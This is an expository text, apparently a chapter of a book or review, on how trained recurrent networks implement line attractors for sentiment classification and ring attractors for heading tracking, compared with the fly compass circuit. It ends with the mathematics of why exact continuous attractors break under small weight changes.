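Unlike the stimuli in the experiments with monkeys and rats, the words of a review carry amounts of evidence that researchers don't control. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan and the other researchers who ran the comparison of architectures described in the previous section applied the fixed-point search to networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They found that the networks add up evidence from the words along a line, much as the 2013 network added up evidence about motion or colour.

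A plain recurrent network and three gated ones were trained separately on each of three datasets: 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, 50,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A network receives one word per step, and a weighted sum of its units' activities after the last word determines whether it classifies the text as positive or negative. The networks were compared with a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word in the vocabulary one fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, regardless of order. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly.

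| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| UGRNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

Yelp was the only dataset where all the gated networks outperformed the bag-of-words model, by 1.7 to 2.5 points. The bag-of-words model outperformed all four networks on IMDB, and it outperformed the plain network on every dataset.

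### Counting words along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the LSTM trained on Yelp as their main example. Two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its state over 1,000 test reviews, far fewer than were needed before training. When they started the network from a typical state and gave it no more words, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

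The search found about 500 slow points for each architecture. Under the search's cut-off, a unit at one of these points typically changes by at most 0.0001 per word, or about 0.02 over a Yelp review of average length (175 words). The points lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the output weights, so moving the state along it changes the predicted sentiment.

At each point, nearly all the eigenvalues corresponded to patterns that fade quickly. The slowest pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so it keeps 84 per cent of its initial size after 175 words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words and keep 17 per cent. The slowest time constant varied along the line from hundreds of words to thousands, and a pattern with a time constant of 300 words would keep only 56 per cent over the same span. The line therefore holds information well over a typical review but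 gradually loses it over a very long one.

The linearized network shows what one word contributes. Let x be the vector that represents the word and J_inp the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. If k steps remain after the word arrives, its effect on the final state is

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_inp x)

where λₐ are the eigenvalues, rₐ the right eigenvectors and ℓₐ the left ones. For the slowest pattern λ₁ is close to 1, so its term hardly depends on when the word arrived. If the other terms have died away, the output, with weights w and constant b, is

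score ≈ b + Σₜ (w · r₁)(ℓ₁ · J_inp xₜ)

Here ℓ₁ is the selection vector. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score as long as J_inp stays the same along the line, so a network that worked only this way would be a bag-of-words classifier. This fits the accuracies in the table well, where the bag of words comes close to the networks or beats them.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the weights of a bag-of-words classifier to choose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, then computed ℓ₁ · J_inp x for each. At all the slow points, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The researchers found the same arrangement in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, though the plain network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

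The linear approximation was good for one step at a time. Starting from the network's true state, the linear system at the nearest slow point predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent of the length of the whole state vector. If a single word moves the state only a little, even a prediction of no change would give a small error by this measure. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so linear dynamics are nearly sufficient for the task, even though the linearized LSTM isn't accurate enough to replace the original.

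A line may also have too few dimensions to describe the attractor. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, fitted a single matrix that predicts each state of an IMDB-trained GRU from the previous state. Four of its eigenvalues had an absolute value above 0.99, with time constants of roughly 10,000, 285, 172 and 172 words. Two of the four corresponding patterns responded to positive words and two to negative words, and they concluded that the attracting set has more than one dimension. However, they padded every review with blanks to 1,000 words, and fewer than 2 per cent of IMDB reviews are longer than 800 words, so at least a fifth of the steps in nearly every review were blank. This could make the fitted dynamics look slower than they are while the network is processing words.

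The shape of the line also depends on the amount of training data. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, trained one larger network to imitate 20 networks trained on IMDB reviews, with an extra input that selected which one to imitate. The larger network's slow points formed a short, thick line when it imitated networks trained on half of the available data and a long, thin one when it imitated networks trained on all of it. The slow points of the original networks may differ in detail, since the analysis used only those of the imitator.

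### Words that change the words after them

A bag-of-words model treats the "not" and "bad" in "not bad" as separate pieces of evidence. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) tested how much the Yelp networks gain from word order by shuffling the words of the test reviews. The best network, a GRU, lost about 4 points of accuracy, which brought it down to about the accuracy of a bag-of-words model. Shuffling did not lower the plain network's accuracy.

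One experiment used an invented language whose words had values from −2 to 2. Of two additional modifier words, one doubled the value of the next word, like "extremely", and the other reversed the sign of the next four, like "not". A GRU trained to report the running total of 50-word texts formed a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while the modifiers pushed it off the line, "extremely" for one step and "not" for four. The input Jacobian J_inp is different off the line, so the same word moves the state differently there.

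A model with two variables shows how this works. Let c be the position along the line and m the distance from it:

c(t+1) = c(t) + v (1 + m(t))

m(t+1) = 0.8 m(t) + a

The value v of a word is −1 for "bad" and 0 for neutral words and modifiers. The push a is 1 for "extremely", −2 for "not" and 0 for other words. Starting from c = 0 and m = 0, the phrases have these effects:

| Phrase | m when "bad" arrives | Change in c |
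|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | −1 |
| extremely bad | 1 | −2 |
| not bad | −2 | +1 |
| not a bad | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| not at all a bad | −1.02 | +0.02 |

The factor 0.8 gives the modifier a time constant of about 4.5 words, so the effect of "not" fades within a phrase, while the line attractor stores the total for the rest of the review.

To find modifiers in the Yelp network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started the GRU at a point on the line, gave it each of the 10,000 most common words in turn, and measured how much J_inp changed. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" and, less obviously, "zero", "two" and "worst". After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 words. Two directions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how modifiers displaced the state from the line, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Neither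 direction appeared in the usual plot of the network's activity, because that plot shows only the directions in which the state varies most.

Words differ in which directions they are sensitive to. The word "stars" is sensitive to the faster direction but not the slower one, and "zero" and "five", which often precede it, push the state only along the faster one. The earlier word therefore changes the later word's push, which is closest to what Pagan and colleagues called input modulation in the rats.

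Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the part of the network's state that lay in the three main modifier directions, at every step of every test review. The network still added up positive and negative words, but "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" no longer differed from "awesome", and accuracy fell about as far as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. They had chosen the modifier directions to be perpendicular to the line, which helps to explain why the network could still add up the words. The test is still the strongest evidence in this case that a description of the dynamics is faithful, because the description correctly predicted which ability the network would lose and which it would keep.

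The GRU also gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state lies well off the line, in a position that strengthens the effect of the words that follow, as "extremely" does. Removing this displacement made the network misclassify 68 more of the 40,000 test reviews. Each word's effect starts out larger than its lasting value and takes about 50 words to settle, so the last words in a review count for more. Adding 50 blank words to the end of each review removed this advantage and made the network misclassify about 20 more test reviews. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of modifiers.

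These mechanisms were added to a bag-of-words classifier to measure how much of the GRU's advantage they explain. The extended classifier had 400 modifier words whose influence decays exponentially, three extra sets of word weights that apply while a modifier is active, and similar adjustments for the beginning and end of each review.

| Classifier | Yelp (per cent correct) | IMDB (per cent correct) |
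|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers, beginning and end | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the extended classifier recovers about 90 per cent of the GRU's lead over the bag of words. On IMDB, it beats the GRU but recovers only about 60 per cent of the LSTM's lead. The IMDB figures are also less stable, because the LSTM in the 2019 study scored 86.93 per cent on the same dataset, nearly 5 points lower than the LSTM here. The extended classifier's similar accuracy to the GRU shows that a line with short-lived departures from it is enough to perform the task about as well. It doesn't prove that the two models work the same way, since the extended classifier learned its weights from the reviews and might make different mistakes.

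The other gated networks processed modifiers similarly. The plain network had no clear modifier directions and responded to "not awesome" much as it did to "awesome". In principle, a plain network could use the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that plain networks are harder to train.

### More than two classes

A single running total is not enough to sort texts into more than two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained the three gated architectures on tasks with several classes. Each network computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. With N classes, there are N − 1 independent differences.

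In networks that sorted text into N classes, the slow points had N − 1 dimensions. With three classes of news articles, they formed a flat, roughly triangular sheet with one class at each corner. A word such as "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner, while most words hardly moved it. The linearized networks had two patterns of activity that lasted about as long as a document, and nearly all the others faded within a few words. With four classes, the slow points filled a tetrahedron. In an invented language with up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions captured more than 95 per cent of the variation.

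Networks trained on Yelp's five-star ratings had a plane of slow points, although five classes would suggest four dimensions and a scale from bad to good would suggest one. The plane's two directions roughly tracked whether a word was positive or negative and how strong it was. One "horrible" was therefore not equivalent to several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. When Aitken and colleagues trained networks on invented reviews whose words varied only in sentiment, the dynamics did not match those of the networks trained on real reviews. They matched well when the words also had a separate score for intensity.

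When a text can have several labels at once, each label is a separate decision, and the total amount of evidence matters too. A network trained to detect admiration and approval in short texts had slow points that formed a roughly square sheet. The sheet has two dimensions for the two labels, which fits a pattern of N dimensions for N labels instead of N − 1.

Aitken and colleagues could predict these dimensions from the data without looking inside a network. They counted how often each word occurred in each class and used a singular value decomposition to find how many independent patterns the counts contained. They found two patterns in the three-class news articles and two in the five-star reviews. A strong penalty on large weights during training reduced the number of dimensions, and a weak one could increase it.

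Line and sheet attractors are a common solution for networks that store the evidence total in their units' activity, but counting evidence doesn't require them. Aitken and Mihalas (2023), in *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, studied networks with no recurrent connections, in which each input temporarily changes the connection strengths. These networks learned to report almost perfectly which of several classes had the most evidence, and their state stayed near a single point-like attractor.

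### Later tests on other networks

These results come from small networks, all dating from before 2025. Later studies have applied similar methods to other tasks and architectures, with mixed results.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* examined networks that sort voice-assistant commands, such as a request for a weather forecast, into seven purposes. The rule of N − 1 predicts six dimensions, but GRUs and plain networks with 20 units used four and LSTMs used five. The slow points didn't form a continuum either. From more than 25,000 starting states, the search found only three stable points and four saddle points in a 16-unit GRU. The final states of the commands still formed seven clusters, so at least four clusters lay away from any stable point the search found. Spoken commands are only a few words long, which may be why these networks don't need a lasting memory. The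 networks were small, and the number of dimensions depended on their size and type.

Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, may learn differently. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compared the dynamics of Mamba networks before and after they learned a simple task that did not involve text. The dynamics hardly changed in most of the networks, which suggests that training mainly adjusted how the output is computed from the state. If the same is true for networks trained on reviews, any slow directions in them could come from the initial design rather than from training. Testing this would require a comparison with the untrained network, like the one Maheswaranathan and colleagues made for their LSTM.

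## Networks trained to track heading

The networks that classified reviews kept totals that could grow without limit in either direction. Heading returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a network that tracks it needs a ring instead of a line. Neuroscientists have mapped the fruit fly's heading circuit connection by connection, so networks trained to track heading can be compared with a biological circuit, which isn't possible for the review networks.

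### The compass in rodents and flies

In rodents, the evidence for a ring comes from the head-direction cells described earlier. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) note in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that the population's activity appears to move along a one-dimensional loop, but nobody has yet been able to measure how these cells connect to one another.

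In the fly, the ring is a visible structure. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found in 2015 that neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped brain region, carry a single bump of activity that moves around it as the fly turns (Simons Foundation, *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017). Researchers call these cells compass neurons. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list the features of the recordings that a ring attractor would produce. The bump follows a landmark and persists when the landmark disappears. When the fly sees two landmarks, the bump locks onto one and only occasionally switches.

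In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons at one place on the ring. The bump moved there and stayed for several seconds without further stimulation. This is direct evidence for a ring attractor, of a kind the choice experiments did not provide.

A second population of cells, often called shift neurons, moves the bump. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) shows how these cells carry signals about turning speed that keep the bump aligned with the fly's heading in darkness. The cells form two groups, one for each direction of turn.

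Noorman and colleagues imaged flies walking on a ball in darkness and found that the activity bump in the fly's compass hardly drifted while the fly stood still. Errors grow large over longer periods that include turning. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) re-analysed recordings from 15 flies and found that, over 40 seconds in darkness, the gap between the bump and the true heading typically changed by about a full turn. The mean squared change was eight times as large as with a bright visual cue.

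### How a ring adds up turns

Noorman and colleagues use a model that is simple enough to solve. Each neuron j prefers a heading θ_j, and its input activity h_j follows

τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] φ(h_k) + c

Here φ turns activity into a firing rate, c is a constant drive, and v is the turning signal. J_I is negative and inhibits all neurons equally. The cosine term makes neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another.

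Suppose the network holds a symmetric bump centred at heading ψ, and let R be the average of φ(h_k) cos(θ_k − ψ) over all neurons. The cosine term gives neuron j the input J_E R cos(θ_j − ψ), and the sine term gives it v R sin(θ_j − ψ). With v = 0, the bump is stationary when h_j equals J_E R cos(θ_j − ψ) plus a constant. If the network has many neurons, this condition can hold for any ψ, so the stationary states form a ring.

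With v above zero, the sine term raises activity on one side of the bump and lowers it on the other. A bump that moves sideways changes in exactly this pattern, so

τ J_E R sin(θ_j − ψ) dψ/dt = v R sin(θ_j − ψ)

dψ/dt = v / (τ J_E)

The bump moves at a speed proportional to v, wherever it starts, and stops when v returns to zero. With τ = 100 ms, J_E = 4 and v = 1, it moves 2.5 radians (about 143 degrees) per second.

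The sine term would require connections that change strength as the animal turns. Two side rings of shift neurons achieve the same thing with fixed connections. Let each side ring copy the bump and send it back displaced by an angle d, one ring in each direction, with strengths g + v and g − v. Writing x for θ_j − θ_k, the sum is

(g + v) cos(x − d) + (g − v) cos(x + d) = 2g cos d cos x + 2v sin d sin x

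The first term on the right helps hold the bump in place, and the second moves it. When the animal isn't turning, the two side rings push the bump equally hard in opposite directions, so the formula predicts that silencing one of them will make the bump drift.

### A network trained only on turning speed

Modellers in the 1990s wired such rings by hand. Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a network to track heading without building in a ring. Its 100 units started with random weights, and each could connect to every other unit but not to itself. Two inputs gave the sine and cosine of the starting heading, and a third gave the angular velocity at each 25 ms step. Over 500 steps, or 12.5 seconds, its two outputs had to give the sine and cosine of the current heading. Training minimized the squared error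 of the outputs plus a penalty on high firing rates. Turning speed averaged about 100 degrees per second, similar to that of rats and flies.

After training, 12 units were silent. Cueva and colleagues sorted the other 88 by what they responded to. Compass units responded to heading but hardly at all to turning. Shifter units responded to both, some to clockwise turns and others to counterclockwise ones. Within each group, the preferred headings covered the whole circle. The untrained network, with its random wiring, had no pronounced tuning of this kind, so the tuning came from training. Training on slower turns produced more compass units, and training on faster turns produced more shifters.

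The pattern in the weights became clear when Cueva and colleagues sorted the units by type and preferred heading. Compass units excited compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. A clockwise shifter excited compass units whose preferred headings lay slightly clockwise of its own and inhibited those on the other side, while counterclockwise shifters did the reverse. These shifter connections are the displaced projection in the formula above and the arrangement that Skaggs and colleagues proposed for the rat.

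To test what each type does, Cueva and colleagues cut the outgoing connections of one type at a time while the network was running.

| Connections cut | During a constant heading | During a steady turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | The bump stays in place | The bump keeps up with the turn |
| From compass units | The bump dissolves into diffuse activity | – |
| From clockwise shifters | The bump drifts counterclockwise | Clockwise turns fail, counterclockwise turns run too fast |
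| From counterclockwise shifters | The bump drifts clockwise | Counterclockwise turns fail |
| From both kinds of shifter | The compass units still hold the bump | – |

The drift after cutting one kind of shifter matches the formula's prediction. The results during turns also agree with an experiment in which inhibiting the fly's shift neurons impaired its ability to track heading. When Cueva and colleagues restored the compass units' connections, a bump formed again without any external input, so the recurrent weights produce it.

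The evidence for a ring attractor is weaker. Cueva and colleagues ran the network 180 times from the same initial state, with different starting headings, no turning and some noise. They plotted the activity along the two directions that captured 91 per cent of its variance. Each run quickly settled on a loop, at a position that depended on its heading, and during turns the state appeared to move from one of these positions to the next. This shows that the loop attracts states and that the network uses it. The analysis gives no speeds or eigenvalues, so it can't distinguish a continuum of resting states from a row of closely spaced ones. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 64 to 256 units on the same kind of task. They found an attracting ring in every network, but the number of fixed points on it varied.

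### How much the task decides in advance

Some of these results follow from the way Cueva and colleagues set up the task. The network outputs the sine and cosine of the heading, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and each output is a weighted sum of firing rates. Any network that outputs heading correctly must therefore have activity that traces a circle when projected onto the two output directions. The penalty on firing rates discourages activity in other directions, since that activity doesn't improve the output. A circular plot is close to guaranteed once training succeeds.

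The penalty on firing rates also favours bumps. A firing rate can't fall below zero, so a single unit could follow the cosine of the heading only with an added constant, as 1 + cos θ. Its mean squared rate would be 1.5, and other units would have to cancel the constant. Two units can give the same output with a combined mean squared rate of 0.5 if one follows the positive half of the cosine and the other follows the negative half with its sign flipped. Each is silent over half the circle, so the penalty favours units with a preferred range of headings.

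The network needs shifters, which are units that respond to a combination of heading and turning. The velocity signal enters through fixed weights, so a given turning speed adds the same vector to the units' activations at every heading. To move the state round a circle, though, the push has to point along the circle, which means in opposite directions at opposite headings. The network can manage this only through its response curves, because a unit far below its threshold barely responds to the velocity signal, while an active one passes it on. The heading determines which units are active, so the same signal can push the state in different directions at different headings.

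The task doesn't guarantee that the circle attracts nearby states, that compass units separate so clearly from shifters, or that the compass units can hold the bump alone. These results are more informative about the trained network than the circular plot is.

The comparison with the fly is mostly qualitative, as Cueva and colleagues acknowledge. The asymmetric connections from shifters to compass units match the fly's anatomy in direction, but each trained shifter excites many compass units, while the fly's connections run one-to-one. The trained shifters also inhibit compass units behind the moving bump. Nobody had observed this connection in the fly, and Cueva and colleagues offer it as a prediction. The pattern of local excitation and distant inhibition matches one that Kim and colleagues inferred from the effects of stimulation rather than from anatomy. Each trained unit can excite some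 units and inhibit others, whereas much of the fly's inhibition comes from a separate cell type, Δ7, which receives input from compass neurons and inhibits those on the opposite side of the ring.

Evolution and gradient descent may have arrived at the same arrangement because a network that receives a velocity signal through fixed connections needs something like shifters. The match therefore doesn't show that flies learn heading by minimizing a similar error. Results from other animals are mixed. The Bernstein Network (2026), a German research network, reported that the zebrafish compass, which had seemed to be a single ring, contains three intermingled rings, as the fly's does. But Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025) point out in *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits* that recordings from mice appear to lack the symmetry that ring models require.

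### Learning the ring from vision

Cueva and colleagues adjusted every weight using the error of the whole network over a whole trial, information that is not available at an individual synapse. In *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022) used a learning rule that needs only information available at the synapse. They propose that vision can teach a young fly path integration, which means keeping track of heading or position by adding up one's own movements.

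Their network has 60 heading cells and two wings of rotation cells, 60 in all, which correspond to the fly's compass and shift neurons. Each heading cell has two compartments. One receives visual input, which creates a bump at the current heading. The other receives input from the other heading cells and the rotation cells. A synapse onto the second compartment changes by

ΔW = η [f(Vᵃ) − f(p Vᵈ)] P

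where Vᵃ is the voltage in the visual compartment, Vᵈ the voltage in the other one, f the function that converts voltage into a firing rate, and P the signal arriving at the synapse. The constants η and p set the learning rate and a scale. The bracket is the cell's actual firing rate minus the rate that its internal inputs predict. If the prediction is too low, active synapses strengthen, and if it is too high, they weaken. Once the prediction is accurate, the internal inputs can replace vision in the dark.

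Vafidis and colleagues started the plastic weights at random and simulated about 22 hours of visual experience. Excitation between neighbouring heading cells developed first, because the visual bump activates neighbours together. The connections from the rotation cells developed next. During a turn, mainly one wing is active, so the learning rule assigns the error to that wing's synapses, and each wing learns to push the bump in its own direction. The learned wiring resembles both the fly's wiring and the wiring that Cueva and colleagues found.

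In darkness, the bump kept pace with turns of up to 500 degrees per second, though it stuck at speeds below about 30. After a minute, most errors were within 60 degrees, much better than real flies achieve. Adding random variation to the learned weights made errors grow faster and raised the speed below which the bump stuck to about 60 degrees per second, closer to the fly's behaviour.

Vafidis and colleagues also simulated Kim's experiment. When they stimulated a nearby location, the bump slid to it. When the location was more than about 90 degrees away, a new bump appeared there before the old one died out, as in the fly. In both cases the bump stayed at the new location for the three minutes they tested. They call the network a quasi-continuous attractor because, with 60 cells, the positions where the bump can rest are separate.

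The learning rule can also recalibrate the compass. Rodents adjust their path integration when virtual reality makes the world rotate at the wrong speed relative to their own turning. When Vafidis and colleagues changed the ratio of these two speeds to values between a quarter and two, the network relearned within three hours. Adult flies show no sign of such plasticity, so the model predicts that it exists in young flies, which nobody has tested.

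This model explains how the connection strengths could arise but not how the ring does, because the visual input already places the heading cells in a circle and each rotation cell has a fixed connection from one heading cell. Cueva and colleagues' network had neither feature, though its training targets supplied a circle in another form.

### Training on the fly's own wiring

A connectome maps all the connections in a piece of nervous system and the number of synapses in each. It doesn't give the strength of each synapse or the neurons' thresholds and time constants, so researchers can fix the wiring and train only these unknowns. *From Synapses to Dynamics* (Duan, Dong and Fiete, 2025) did this for the fly's heading circuit, with all cells of a type sharing parameters. Although the measured wiring is much less regular than a textbook ring attractor, the trained network held a bump of activity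 robustly and integrated a range of turning speeds accurately.

Yad and Nabila asked whether such a model depends on which map it starts from. They used maps of four flies, plus five alternative versions of some of those maps that differed only in how the software or its users had processed the images. In networks of 409 to 434 neurons, they trained one gain per neuron or per cell type, along with input and output weights. The task was to hold a cued heading for 40 steps without turning. Of the 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, and 31 of those met preregistered criteria for a ring attractor.

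Changing all the weights by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. In the model, such a change multiplies activity by about 1.01 per step along a direction where feedback exactly cancels decay, so activity grows by about half over 40 steps.

The rings also attracted states only weakly. The registered criterion required the state to return to the ring at least five times as fast as it drifted along it, so a network with almost no drift could pass even if it returned slowly. In the four pilot networks with real wiring, the second-slowest activity pattern had a time constant of about 40 to 330 steps, as long as the test or longer. Within one trial, these networks had two slow directions, so they were closer to a plane attractor than to a ring that quickly corrects errors.

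Networks failed when Yad and Nabila moved the trained parameters to another fly's wiring. Median errors were 82 to 92 degrees, and guessing would give 90. Training with noise made the networks less precise but more robust. Yad and Nabila then moved the noise-trained networks to the new wiring and refitted about 30 gains, one per cell type.

| New wiring | Median error before refitting | After refitting |
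|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering of weak connections | 45° | 8° |
| Same fly, different software for detecting synapses | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

Using different detection software worsened the results about as much as using a different fly, so a match between a trained network and one connectome depends partly on how that connectome was made.

The evidence conflicts on whether the fly's particular wiring is necessary. In a pilot by Yad and Nabila, networks with heavily shuffled wiring also held a heading to within a few degrees, although they stored it on a distorted loop. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found the opposite with 155 neurons from one connectome. Instead of training the network, Liu tried 400 combinations of six unknown parameters. The real wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent after shuffling the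 shift neurons' connections, 5 per cent after shuffling the outputs of the Δ7 cells, and none after rewiring the whole circuit.

The difference probably comes from how many parameters each study could adjust. Yad and Nabila trained separate biases and output weights for individual neurons, which can compensate for scrambled wiring, while Liu had six parameters for the whole circuit. Firing rates in Liu's model also level off at a maximum, which keeps the bump from growing even without precise tuning and may explain why so many parameter combinations worked.

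Liu sent opposite velocity signals to the left and right shift neurons, as the fly does, and the real wiring integrated turns well. In an earlier study, Yad sent the same signal to both sides, and the real wiring had an error of 55 degrees, compared with 66 degrees for ignoring the turns altogether. With strength g + v on both sides, the sine terms in the formula for the side rings cancel, so nothing moves the bump in a symmetric ring.

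## What the trained ring consists of

Cueva and colleagues' analysis of their heading network did not determine whether its state can rest anywhere on the ring or only at a few points. An exact continuum of resting states is very unlikely, because almost any change to a network's weights destroys it. Researchers disagree about whether the lack of an exact continuum matters, and the answer depends largely on how long the network has to store the heading.

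### Why an exact line breaks

Let c be the position along a network's slow direction, and let dc/dt = g(c). An ordinary stable fixed point is where g crosses zero from positive to negative. A small change in the weights changes g slightly, which shifts the crossing but does not remove it. For example, adding 0.01 to the right side of dc/dt = −c moves the stable point from 0 to 0.01.

On a line attractor, g is zero everywhere, so the fixed points are not zero crossings, which would survive small changes to g. If g becomes 0.01, no fixed points remain, and if it becomes 0.01 sin(c), only those where the sine is zero remain. A system is structurally unstable if arbitrarily small changes can remove or rearrange its fixed points in this way. A line attractor therefore needs exact weights, a requirement known as the fine-tuning problem, which Fee illustrated with the eye-position circuit.

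In a 2024 talk, Ságodi and colleagues pointed out that temperature, alcohol and constant fluctuations in synaptic strength alter a brain's dynamics. Artificial networks have a similar problem, because training changes their weights in small, partly random steps. Even if one step produced an exact continuous attractor, the next would almost certainly destroy it.

Ságodi and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of two units that inhibit each other, the bounded line attractor:

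dx/dt = −x + [Wx + b]₊

Here [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both entries of b are 1, the two off-diagonal weights in W are −1, and the diagonal ones are 0. To see what happens when the inhibition changes, write the off-diagonal weights as −w:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − w x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − w x₁]₊

While both brackets are positive, the sum and the difference of the activities change independently:

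d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = 2 − (1 + w)(x₁ + x₂)

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (w − 1)(x₁ − x₂)

With w = 1, the sum settles at 1 and the difference never changes. The fixed points fill the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with eigenvalues of −2 across the segment and 0 along it.

If the inhibition increases by 1 per cent, to w = 1.01, the eigenvalue along the line becomes 0.01, so the difference between the units grows. The midpoint, now at about (0.4975, 0.4975), is a saddle point, and the two ends are stable. At (1, 0), for example, unit 1 inhibits unit 2 with a strength of 1.01, which outweighs unit 2's constant input of 1 and keeps unit 2 silent.

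With w = 0.99, the eigenvalue is −0.01 and the difference x₁ − x₂ shrinks. The only fixed point is stable and lies at about (0.5025, 0.5025), because the inhibition is too weak to silence either unit. The table shows the difference over time for a network that starts at (0.7, 0.3).

| Time | w = 0.99 | w = 1 | w = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
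| 100 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The three networks have different fixed points but are almost indistinguishable for the first few units of time. By 100 units, one has lost most of the stored value and another has moved it to one of two extremes.

If w instead stays at 1 and the constant input to unit 1 rises to 1.01, the difference grows at a steady 0.01 per unit of time until unit 2 falls silent. Activity on a perturbed line can therefore drift away from the middle, towards it, or steadily to one end. These are the kinds of drift that appeared in the networks trained to choose between motion and colour.

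Suppose instead that all four weights change by small random amounts. The end at (1, 0) remains a resting state if the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 changes by less than the weight from unit 1 to itself does (counting a decrease as a negative change), which happens half the time. The same holds independently for the other end, so both ends are stable in a quarter of cases, with a saddle point between them. In the other three quarters there is a single stable point, either at one end or between them. Ságodi and colleagues calculate the same probabilities. The line remains only if the four changes balance exactly, which has probability zero.

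### The slow manifold that remains

In each perturbed version, the state still quickly moves onto a line close to the old one. With w = 1.01, the sum settles at 0.995 instead of 1, with a time constant of about 0.5, while the difference changes over about 100 units of time. The new line is about 0.0035 from the old one.

Neil Fenichel proved in 1971 that this happens generally. In the form that Ságodi and colleagues use, his theorem applies to a continuous attractor that has finite extent and attracts nearby states at a rate that is nowhere close to zero, a property called normal hyperbolicity. After a small enough change in the dynamics, a manifold of the same shape remains nearby, at a distance roughly proportional to the size of the change. It still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it unless they leave through an edge. Motion along it is slow, at a speed also roughly proportional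 to the size of the change.

The theorem does not determine where on the manifold the state will come to rest. To a first approximation, the position c along the manifold changes as dc/dt = ε g(c), where ε is the size of the weight change and g depends on its direction, meaning which weights change and in what proportion. Halving ε halves the speed at every point but does not move the zeros of g, so the state drifts more slowly towards the same few resting points.

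This explains a result that Sussillo and Barak left unexplained. When they added noise to the weights of their moving-average network, the sheet of slow points stayed in about the same place, but the speed at those points increased.

The theorem's conditions are still restrictive. "Sufficiently small" may mean very small if the manifold attracts states only weakly, as in the fly networks that Yad and Nabila trained, where a 1 per cent change in the weights caused large errors. The theorem does not cover an infinite plane, although Ságodi and colleagues argue that real neural activity is always bounded. It also assumes smooth dynamics. For units with a sharp threshold, as in the two-unit example, it requires the manifold to attract every state.

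Ságodi and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. Suppose a network has a slow manifold of finite extent that attracts nearby states much faster than they move along it, and let η be the greatest speed on the manifold. Then some change of size η or less turns the manifold into an exact continuous attractor, so η is an upper limit on how far the network is from having one. The proof subtracts the velocity at every point on the manifold, which makes each a fixed point, and fades the subtraction out a short distance away.

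The converse is weaker than it sounds, because the change is to the equations of motion, and the network may have no setting of its weights that produces it. The converse also limits only the size of the change, whereas Fenichel's theorem requires the slopes of the change to be small too.

The greatest speed also limits the memory error. A state that moves no faster than η can travel at most ηt in time t. Averaged over all starting points on the manifold, this gives

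average distance from the starting state ≤ t × η

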